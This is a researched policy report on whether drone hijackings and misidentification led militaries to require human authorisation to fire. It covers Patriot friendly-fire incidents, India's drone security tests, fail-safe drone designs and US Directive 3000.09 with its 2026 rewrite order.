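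The closest example of a rule that followed a hijacking also comes from India. Asianet Newsable's *India Mandates 20-Point Security Testing for Military Drones*, published in March 2026, reports that an Indian drone had strayed into Chinese-controlled territory the year before. Chinese forces supposedly took control of it, flew it briefly and returned it. The drone was believed to be Israeli, with an encrypted data link. Indian Defense News' *Indian Army's ADB Finalizes Zero-Tolerance Framework To Purge Chinese Components* (2026) also claims that a hijacking near the northern border accelerated the new rules, but attributes the hijacking to Chinese autopilots.

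These may be two different incidents, or two versions of one story that differ on the equipment. Neither article names an official who confirms the takeover, and neither mentions a weapon on the drone. If the story is true, it is some evidence that a state tightened its drone rules partly because of a hijacking.

India tightened its rules on equipment. A supplier's drone has to pass ten hardware checks and ten software tests. Some of these check whether the drone starts only with approved software, whether its encryption keys are unique, and whether an intruder could reinstall an older, weaker version of the firmware. None of the tests that Asianet Newsable lists concerns who decides to fire. The framework covers only small drones for now, so it would not apply to a large Israeli surveillance drone.

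It is unclear how firmly the framework is in force. Asianet Newsable called it compulsory in March, but Indian Defense News describes the March version as a draft that was reportedly still awaiting approval in August. A finalised version was reported later.

The Indian army has opened a laboratory in Delhi to look for hidden commands and remote access in drones, but some of its units still ask for Chinese equipment. Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026) reports that the Drone Federation of India, an industry body, found 689 tenders specifying Chinese drones or components between March 2021 and November 2026. Army units issued 580 of them, including 104 after the laboratory opened.

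The federation's president told Khan (2026), in *Indian Army buying Chinese-made drone components, says DFI president*, that the orders were small and the parts were mostly for training and assembly. His members would presumably gain from the blanket ban he wants, although the tenders are public.

Germany's response to the October 2026 attack on Quantum Systems was quicker and more limited. The Bundeswehr stopped flying the company's drones as a precaution, which kept the company out of a recent exercise with the army, according to Financial Times sources cited by Antena 3. The company later confirmed the suspension. A spokesperson said the drones were flying again and that the Bundeswehr had been the only customer to ground them, according to UA.News' *Quantum Systems drones for Bundeswehr resume flights after cyberattack*.

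Grounding the drones made sense if the Bundeswehr doubted its ground-control software, since a hijacker cannot fly a grounded drone. But Abendzeitung's *Bayerischer Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff* (2026) notes that the company had so far concentrated on reconnaissance and surveillance drones. As in India, the security problem arose in unarmed aircraft.

### How Patriot crews lost and regained the decision to fire

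The Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

When the US Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies had found that the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, according to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, an account of his 35 years of work with the system. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because intercepting Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles was too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. The army had great confidence in it after the war. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, but his warning had no effect.

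In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened next:

1. A Patriot battery that was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles began to track the Tornado. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, flying straight at the battery.

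2. The battery sent an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. No reply came. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not set off a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of query that could have identified the aircraft.

3. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through another battery and could see only part of the air traffic around them.

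4. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both men on the Tornado.

The British inquiry found several contributory causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad, because they covered many models from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The published summary's recommendations cover identification equipment, airspace planning and sharing lessons, but do not include a new rule on who may fire.

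The inquiry also reported that the crew launched the missile. That suggests people made the decision, although they relied on a false classification and had very little time. The Tornado case is therefore an uncertain example of a weapon firing without human authorisation.

A day later a Patriot battery locked its radar on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted this as the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriots. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if crews could not tell an aircraft from a missile, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement".

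Commanders had already tried a similar measure. After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a second check before each shot.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them as a missile, and the air-defence command centre accepted the report. Then a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Each report made the others seem more reliable, and the operators grew more confident in their shared mistake.

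The official summary and Hawley's account differ on how the launch happened. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. Hawley adds that radar interference had created the track and that there was no incoming missile. The interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found the Hornet, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

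In Hawley's account, nobody knowingly authorised the shot, and people fired by accident through a procedure meant to give them a second look. According to the official version, people did authorise it, but on bad information. Hawley later studied the incidents for the army and knew the system extremely well, but he published his account fourteen years after the event. The Defense Science Board was more cautious about all three incidents and wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

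The military then tightened control over firing more than once.

| Period | Firing arrangement | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| From 1984 | Guidance tells crews not to use automatic mode | The Patriot does not fire |
| From the 1991 Gulf War | Crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles | It fires |
| After the Tornado, March 2003 | Automatic mode stays on, with launchers on standby | It does not fire, but may do so as soon as someone readies a launcher |
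| After the Hornet, April 2003 | The Air Force must specifically authorise every shot, even in self-defence | It does not fire |
| After the army's review, by 2011 | A control called Weapon Safe requires an operator's consent to each engagement | It does not fire |

The Air Force's rule largely took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask another headquarters for permission to fire. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky. The Air Force still held the authority to give that permission when he wrote in 2017.

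Weapon Safe was a more practical answer because it had the same effect as leaving the launchers on standby but avoided the problem that may have led to White's death. Hawley described it in Armed Forces Journal as "a step back from fully automated engagement operations". Automatic mode remained, and Hawley defends heavy automation against large missile salvos, which could overwhelm a person who had to approve each shot.

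The Patriot's history therefore almost matches the popular claim about drones. The army first kept automatic firing switched off, then allowed it, and the military restricted it again after a disaster. There is good evidence that mistaken identity prompted this restriction, rather than a hijacking.

### Why buyers wanted a person behind the Super aEgis II

The Super aEgis II is a gun turret that the South Korean company DoDAAM revealed in 2010. It can find and track a moving target from a great distance. In theory it can also fire without a person, but in practice an operator must give a manual command before it shoots.

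Jungsuk Park, a senior engineer at the company, said in the BBC Future article *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2015) that the turret "wasn't initially designed this way". The original could fire automatically, but Park said all of the customers asked for safeguards because "they were concerned the gun might make a mistake". He added that the safeguards were not technologically difficult for the company.

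This cautious choice was also a commercial success. *Killer robots soldiers that never sleep* reports the company's claim that it sold more than 30 turrets, each as part of a defence system costing over $40 million, and describes turrets in active use in the Middle East.

The evidence comes from one engineer at a firm that benefits from appearing responsible, and he does not name the customers. It is still useful, because buyers who asked for a restriction on an expensive weapon presumably cared about it. But the turret is a weaker example of a return to human authorisation than the Patriot. The company changed the design at the request of customers who worried that the gun might make a mistake, and there is no report that any of them had used the automatic version and then stopped.

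### Why mistakes and insecure links led to different remedies

The Patriot's software misidentified a British aircraft, and a person can sometimes correct such a mistake with information the software lacks. A crew that knew the aircraft was due to land nearby might have held its fire. But requiring an operator's consent does little good if the operator sees only the software's false symbol on the screen. That is why the Defense Science Board wanted better communications between air-defence systems as well as more operator control.

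A hijacked drone takes commands from an outsider or follows a false position. Requiring another approval from its rightful operator does not fix the vulnerable receiver or software. Encryption, authentication and uncompromised components address those weaknesses more directly. A separate approval might also stop some hijackers from firing, depending on how the approval is sent to the weapon, but no government that responded to the known breaches publicly gave this as its reason for a new rule.

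The decision to require human authorisation also depends on how dangerous it is to wait for a person. In 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board put at 4,000 to 1. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so automatic firing was seldom needed and carried a large risk of killing the wrong people. The board accepted that the Patriot's automatic design would suit a heavy missile attack. If Iraq had fired hundreds of missiles, the military might have kept automatic firing despite the loss of the two aircraft.

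Liability may have played a part, but the evidence is thinner. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown and concluded that the missile crew had followed existing rules. Central Command also decided against disciplinary action over the Hornet. Yet Hawley recalls that an army board had recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who gave the order about the launchers, because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

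It is hard to blame someone for a shot they did not knowingly order. Requiring explicit consent makes it easier to tell who decided to fire, and a state that buys an armed turret may want that clarity in case the turret kills a passer-by. This motive is an inference, since Park mentioned only mistakes, and Hawley explains Weapon Safe as a way to prevent automatic engagements and give operators effective control.

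Insecure links also make human authorisation harder to keep. Patriot operators sit with their battery, but drone operators may be many kilometres from the weapon. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, points out that a human in the loop needs a communications link, time to decide and attention to spare. Near the front in Ukraine, jamming routinely cuts the link, so if drones must wait for approval, many never attack.

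Militaries therefore have a strong reason to respond to electronic attack with more autonomy. Last-mile autonomy preserves human authorisation, but other designs are more autonomous. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

The same article reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, has argued that it must be possible to take the human out of the loop when necessary, according to a Guardian report summarised by the Russian news portal Mail.ru. One official told the Financial Times that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

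## Would a human in the loop stop a hijacker?

A human in the loop can stop some hijackers. If an intruder adds a false target to an operator's list, the operator may recognise it as a school or a friendly position and refuse to attack. But if the intruder takes over the control link and sends the firing command himself, the drone accepts it as human authorisation and the operator gets no chance to refuse.

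The person who authorises a strike is usually far from the drone, so the authorisation has to travel over a link that an enemy can jam or capture. A designer can remove the link, but then nobody can refuse a strike or call it off.

### Cutting the link removes the human too

Scaleout, the Swedish company that Hellander runs, took part in a demonstration in early 2026 that shows both sides of this trade-off. After someone pressed a button to start the system, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the objects it found, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it, all in under 320 seconds. The mission needed no communication, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, though a pilot stood by to take over.

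An enemy cannot hijack a drone in flight through a link that the drone does not use. But a standby pilot also needs a link, and so does the overseer Hellander wants on hand to shut down a compromised drone.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre considered whether a military should cut the link to human operators to keep hackers out. He thought this "would be a strange choice". Malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, much as portable drives carried it into Creech Air Force Base. Cutting the link may make a break-in less likely, but an intruder who does get in could cause far more harm because nobody can retake control.

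Even a drone that fights without a link usually connects to something between missions. In a later Scaleout trial with the Swedish air force, engineers cut the connection to one of two computers. The disconnected computer kept analysing images, and when the connection returned it sent its backlog, including updates to its recognition software. Scaleout's system lets devices train their software locally and share the updates. Hellander recommends this approach because sensitive data stays on the device. But if the checks on shared updates fail, they could spread tampered software from one device to many.

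### What an operator can and cannot catch

Scharre recounts an American air strike in the Kosovo war that shows how a person can catch a bad target. On 17 April 1999, two F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a guided weapon at coordinates from the air operations centre, and an officer on board the jet steered it using the infrared camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

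The officer would have seen the same steeple if a hacker had changed the coordinates. He could catch the error because the camera gave him information that did not come from the target list. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had no such view and relied on the computer, which had misidentified the aircraft. An intruder who can alter both the target list and the operator's screen might therefore get the operator to approve the wrong target.

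Operators can also stop a fleet after something goes wrong. Scharre compares them to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. His example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator then checks each target and presses a button to authorise the shot. If one interception goes wrong, the operator can withhold the next, so the first mistake may still kill someone but does not automatically lead to a second. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* likewise argues that the risk of rapid attacks on their own forces gives militaries a reason to keep people involved.

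None of this helps against an intruder who already has valid access to the firing command. The rightful operator may learn of the attack only when the weapon fires. It also doesn't help when an attacker steers a one-way drone or spoofs its navigation after launch, because neither attack needs a new approval.

An intruder who can rewrite a weapon's software may also be able to delete the requirement for approval, if that requirement exists only in software. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, has described ten weapon systems in which an operator still approves each attack but the approval "could technically be removed". PAX is concerned that the weapons' owners, rather than intruders, might remove it.

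A hijacker who controls the link may also be able to stop Hellander's overseer from switching the weapon off. Scharre points out that people who supervise automatic defences on ships and bases have wired connections and can physically disable the weapon. A remote supervisor has only software, so the same attack could start the wrong strikes and lock the supervisor out.

### Can identical weapons all fail at once?

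Scharre argues for keeping humans in the loop because it limits what he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon could do between going wrong and someone stopping it. This grows with the size of the warhead, the number of munitions, the area the weapon can reach and the time before a person can intervene. An autonomous weapon can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, whereas one that must wait for approval can attack only one before its operator reconsiders.

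He then extends the argument to whole fleets. Weapons with the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Thousands of human operators are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Autonomous weapons could therefore fail less often than human-controlled ones and still be more dangerous, because a single flaw could turn a large number of them on their own side.

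Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one event disables several systems that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where an earthquake in 2011 cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

Wilson and Donnelly imagine a deliberate version for drones. An attacker slightly alters the values that a swarm's software uses to recognise targets, or the confidence level required for a strike, and the whole swarm attacks civilian infrastructure instead of military targets.

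An enemy can also exploit shared software without altering it. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted recognition software in the drone's wreckage. Reading that code could help an enemy work out which shapes attract every drone that runs it and build decoys to match, although it does not give the enemy control of those drones.

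Scharre's argument is weaker in its contrast with human-controlled weapons, because remotely piloted drones can fail together. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left US Navy drone boats adrift off California (Jeans 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, Reuters). About two dozen boats lost contact for nearly an hour, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. In an earlier test the network had struggled with the load from several vessels at once. An outage in Ukraine also upset American allies, Tucker reported in October 2026 (*The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*).

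The lost connections show that two dozen remotely controlled craft can depend on one service, though nobody hijacked the boats. Piloted drones may also share firmware, ground-control programs and update servers. The intruders at Quantum Systems, for example, targeted a program that served many customers. A hijacker who found a flaw in any of these shared systems might reach a whole fleet, whether or not its strikes required human authorisation.

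Scharre's argument therefore works best as a warning about shared components. Autonomous targeting software is an especially dangerous example because an attacker who corrupts it on 100 drones can let them find the wrong targets by themselves. If the attacker captured 100 piloted drones instead, they would still have to fly them and find targets for them, perhaps with 100 pilots.

No intruder is publicly known to have turned a fleet of autonomous weapons on its owner. In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, and he reasoned mostly from accidents in nuclear plants, spacecraft and air-defence systems. More autonomous weapons exist now, but the evidence for a mass hijacking still comes from comparisons with similar systems.

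### An illustrative fleet of 100 drones

A small calculation with invented figures shows why it is hard to choose between piloted and autonomous fleets.

Suppose a military sends out 100 remotely piloted drones, each with a separate link that has a 2 percent chance of being taken over. On average, hijackers would capture 100 × 0.02 = 2 drones. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance of at least one hijacking is about 87 percent.

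Now suppose the 100 drones are autonomous and run the same software, which has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised on each mission. The average number of drones hijacked per mission falls to 0.5, but the attacker gets all 100 in one mission out of 200 and none in the rest.

Finally, the military goes back to piloted drones and adds a separately authenticated firing command. A hijacker who takes over the flight controls can fire only if this check fails, which happens 5 percent of the time. The chance that a hijacker can fire a given drone's weapons is therefore 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. Across the fleet, that gives an average of 0.1 such drones and a 9.5 percent chance of at least one.

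| Fleet of 100 (illustrative) | Average number a hijacker can use as weapons | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, separate links | 2 | 87% | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Piloted, with authenticated firing command | 0.1 | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| Autonomous, shared software | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 in 200, and then all 100 |

On average, the autonomous fleet loses a quarter as many drones as the piloted fleet without the extra check, but a commander who fears a mass attack would prefer the piloted fleet. The autonomous fleet is the worse choice if losing all 100 drones at once is more than 400 times as bad as losing one. That is plausible if 100 drones arriving together can overwhelm a base's defences but two can't.

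The extra check makes the piloted fleet safer than the autonomous one by average losses, and nearly rules out a mass attack. But both results for the piloted fleet hold only if the failures are independent. If the 2 percent were the chance that someone finds a flaw in a radio that all 100 drones share, the average loss would still be two drones, but the piloted fleet would have a 2 percent chance of losing every drone, four times the autonomous fleet's risk. Likewise, the authenticated command adds little protection if the intruder who captures the link can also steal its key.

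Small probabilities like these are also very hard to estimate. Scharre notes that the physicist Richard Feynman found people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. If experts disagree about a drone's software by even a fraction of that range, the autonomous fleet could be clearly the best or the worst option in the table.

If jamming cuts 60 of the 100 links, and a hijacker can't use a dead link either, the average number of hijackings among the 40 connected drones falls to 0.8, and the chance of at least one falls to about 55 percent. With authenticated firing, the figures are 0.04 and about 4 percent.

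The piloted fleet is now safer, but only 40 of its 100 drones can attack, while all 100 autonomous drones can. The commander would have to launch 250 piloted drones to keep 100 connected. The losses from jamming are certain and visible, whereas a corrupted software update may never happen.

### What the safeguards cost

Designers have several ways to keep some human control without leaving the drone wide open.

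| Design | Cost in range | Cost in speed | Effect on human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated firing command | Little, but needs a working link | Very small | Keeps it |
| Two-person approval | Little, but needs a working link | Higher, since two people must respond | Adds a second opinion |
| Fibre-optic cable | High | The reel makes the drone heavier and less agile | Keeps it until impact |
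| Last-mile autonomy | Little | None | Ends it when the software takes over |
| Limits on area and time | Shortens the search | None | Leaves the choice of target to software in an autonomous weapon |
| No new targets after link loss | Confines new attacks to places with a link | Jamming can halt new attacks | Keeps it |

**Authenticated firing commands** work best when the part that arms or releases the weapon has its own key, separate from the flight controls. The operator's device signs a message that names the drone and the target and expires after a few seconds. The release mechanism checks the signature and rejects copies of old messages. On a one-way drone, the same check could control whether the warhead arms, so a drone that a hijacker steered into a friendly building would hit it without exploding.

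A firing command contains very little data, which helps against jamming. Scharre describes a drone that sends its controller a picture of a target and waits for approval, which needs far less capacity than live video. Jam-resistant links can carry such messages over limited distances, so he suggests putting the controller in a nearby aircraft or vehicle, though this exposes the controller to more danger. Where satellite links work, the controller can stay farther away. Singsit (2026) reports in *US Navy remotely controls MQ-25A from carrier via satellite* that a US Navy aircraft carrier at sea controlled a refuelling drone more than 2,100 miles away in October 2026.

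Two-person approval, which prevents one officer from launching a nuclear weapon alone, would help most on drones if each person used a separate device and key. In the illustrative fleet, two independent checks that each fail 5 percent of the time would both fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and the average number of drones a hijacker could fire would drop from 0.1 to 0.005. Most of that benefit disappears if both approvals pass through one compromised ground station. Two people looking at the same false picture may also both approve. Waiting for a second approval might be acceptable for a large drone watching a building for hours, but a small drone chasing a truck may not have time.

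A **fibre-optic cable**, a thin glass thread that unwinds from a reel as the drone flies, can replace the radio link. Both armies in Ukraine use drones controlled this way. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, and an outsider cannot take over the drone by transmitting a stronger signal. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, so a late change of mind like the one over Serbia is still possible.

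The fibre-optic cable commonly limits a small drone to about 10 to 20 kilometres. Longer reels exist, but fibre is useless for a long-range strike on a refinery. The reel uses weight capacity that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the cable can snag or break. A fibre link also does not protect against tampered firmware or an intruder in the ground station.

**Last-mile autonomy** reduces range less and needs the link only until the software takes over. The United States and Germany supplied Ukraine with some 33,000 kits of one type for this purpose, according to Wilson and Donnelly. If 30 of the 60 broken links in the illustrative fleet broke only after the software had taken over, 70 drones could attack instead of 40.

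The drawback is that an operator who loses the link also loses the final chance to stop the strike. The officer in the F-15E changed his mind three seconds before impact, but a last-mile drone with a dead link would have hit the church. These kits also bring back Scharre's problem of shared software, though on a smaller scale, because a corrupted kit could hit something beside the chosen target but would have only seconds to go wrong.

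**Limits on area and time** apply the same idea to weapons that search for their own targets. Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that operators fire at a known or likely radar. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty software, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find a wrong target, and a much larger area to search.

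*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that the drone in the Scaleout demonstration also operated within limits and relied on a map that a person had drawn. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an American requirement that a weapon complete its attack within the time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. A jammed weapon can't ask, so it can only stop. An intruder who can rewrite the software may also be able to widen the map or extend the time limit. A separate timer that disarms the warhead would be harder for the intruder to reach.

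**Behaviour after link loss** determines whether a jammed drone can choose new targets without human approval. Scharre distinguishes three settings. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets a person has already authorised, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" drone may choose new targets, so an enemy who jams it removes the human from the loop.

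The fail-safe setting protects human authorisation best, but it lets an enemy block new attacks with a jammer. It also does not settle where the drone should go. If it flies home by satellite navigation, a spoofer may lead it elsewhere, which is how an Iranian engineer said his country captured the RQ-170. If it lands where it is, the enemy may recover its software. A drone that destroys itself avoids both problems, but its owner loses the aircraft, and the wreckage may fall on people.

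## What do national rules require now?

None of the main drone powers is known to have a binding, published rule that a person must authorise every lethal drone strike. The United States has the most detailed public policy, but it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and senior officials may approve weapons that attack without human authorisation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of that policy within 90 days, but no new text appears to have become public by early December. Most other governments have published either broad promises of human control or nothing.

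### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets the US definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the original version in November 2012. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted it, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the version that replaced it in January 2023.

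The central requirement in both versions is that designers must make sure the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring human authorisation to fire, because the judgement can come from a commander who never sees the target, and the word "appropriate" leaves the amount of judgement open.

The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of human judgement applies to every situation. The paper adds that human judgement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

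Suppose a commander sends a drone over an enemy airfield for thirty minutes to select and attack radar vehicles on its own. She has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and has considered who else might be there. Senior officials could find that this is enough human judgement for that weapon. Its attacks would still break a rule requiring human authorisation to fire, because nobody approves the attack on any particular vehicle.

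Officials have nevertheless described the directive as a human-in-the-loop rule. In a June 2026 news report by NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Pentagon also said, in the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

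These statements misdescribe the written American rule, which sets out how to get approval for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. That procedure would have no purpose if every strike needed human authorisation. The statements may still be true of current American practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

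The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 contains no equivalent promise about drones.

### Which drones need senior approval

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, which the 2023 version divides into two stages:

1. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon.

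2. Before the military puts it into use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, these officials check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement and keeps its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. They also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets, how well the weapon is protected against tampering, and the results of a legal review. At the second stage they need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A later version needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved.

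Many weapons do not need this review. The table applies the 2023 text to some of the drones described earlier.

| Drone | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers it by fibre-optic cable until impact | Probably a manually guided munition, outside the directive | No |
| Last-mile autonomy on a target the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised interceptor that selects incoming drones during a mass attack on a staffed base | Supervised autonomous, for local defence | No |
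| Supervised interceptor that protects an uncrewed boat | Supervised autonomous, under an exemption added in 2023 | No |
| Attack drone that hunts for tanks by itself | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Attack drone that hunts for people by itself | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The two interceptors may attack without human authorisation or senior review, as long as somebody supervises them (a human "on the loop") and they target only equipment, not people. The 2012 version had a similar exemption for protecting bases and crewed vehicles, but not drones, so the 2023 revision slightly widened the range of weapons exempt from senior review.

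American policy does not prohibit the attack drones in the last two rows. The reviewers could reject them, but could also approve a drone that searches for people and kills them without human authorisation, if they considered the human judgement exercised beforehand appropriate and the lawyers found the weapon lawful.

A weapon's category also depends on how its makers and commanders intend to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, which can carry out a mission alone but has had an operator who makes the final decision. Under the directive, commanders may not later use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions unless it has specific approval. Without that approval, a commander may not switch a semi-autonomous drone to searching for its own targets because the link is poor that day.

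The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The waiver paragraph in the 2023 version omits that exception, but a separate clause still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews, so lawyers probably keep their role. Waivers may now be easier to request, because the 2012 text named three officials together, while the 2023 text lets any one of four ask.

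Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### When the link fails or an outsider interferes

The 2012 directive had an unusually clear rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft that lost contact with their operators. If communications were "degraded or lost", the weapon could select and attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone could finish its attack on a howitzer that its operator had chosen, but it could not look for another one. This is close to the "fail-safe" setting that Scharre later described.

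Even that rule was only a condition for avoiding the senior review, and another paragraph allowed the reviewers to approve weapons that did not meet the conditions. In 2012 they could in principle have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing its link.

The Department of Defense removed the lost-link rule from its 2023 version, which gives no reason for the removal. Other clauses partly replace it. A drone designed to start choosing targets when an enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, so it needs the senior review, unlike a drone intended to attack only targets an operator has selected.

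The change may therefore make little difference if designers classify a weapon honestly. But the old rule specified what a drone must not do at a specific, predictable moment. The new version relies on the weapon's intended use and on general requirements to prevent failures, and engineers have to work out what those mean for a jammed drone.

The directive has covered hijacking since its first version in 2012, which repeatedly refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Carter signed that version eleven months after Iran displayed the captured RQ-170, but the text does not mention that drone, and the timing does not show that its capture led to the directive. The 2012 definition of failure also included enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of suppliers, as the Federation of American Scientists noted when the directive came out.

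Both versions address takeovers through requirements for equipment and testing: protection against tampering, secure software, and trials against an enemy who adapts. The 2023 text replaces "loss of control" with outsiders "interfering with the operation of the system", which can also cover jamming and spoofing that don't give anyone control of the drone. It adds requirements for repeated cyber testing, monitoring after the weapon enters service, and resistance to attacks that deceive AI software.

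The newer version's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. This does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of this directive requires a person to approve every strike, although the first mentions the danger of outsiders gaining control and the second mentions outside interference. If hijackings had persuaded the Pentagon to restore human authorisation, this directive is the most obvious place for the change to appear. The 2023 version has more detailed clauses on cyber security, but it drops the one rule that clearly stopped a disconnected drone from choosing new targets.

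### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update must account for rapid changes in AI, "respect the chain of command", and fit the memorandum's broader policy.

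That policy is mainly about adopting AI faster. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and using commercial and open-source AI. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders responsible for using it lawfully. But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition even if the human did not authorise any strike.

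The memorandum also requires government agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without government approval. This requirement followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons, so it was probably meant to restrain suppliers as well as enemy hackers.

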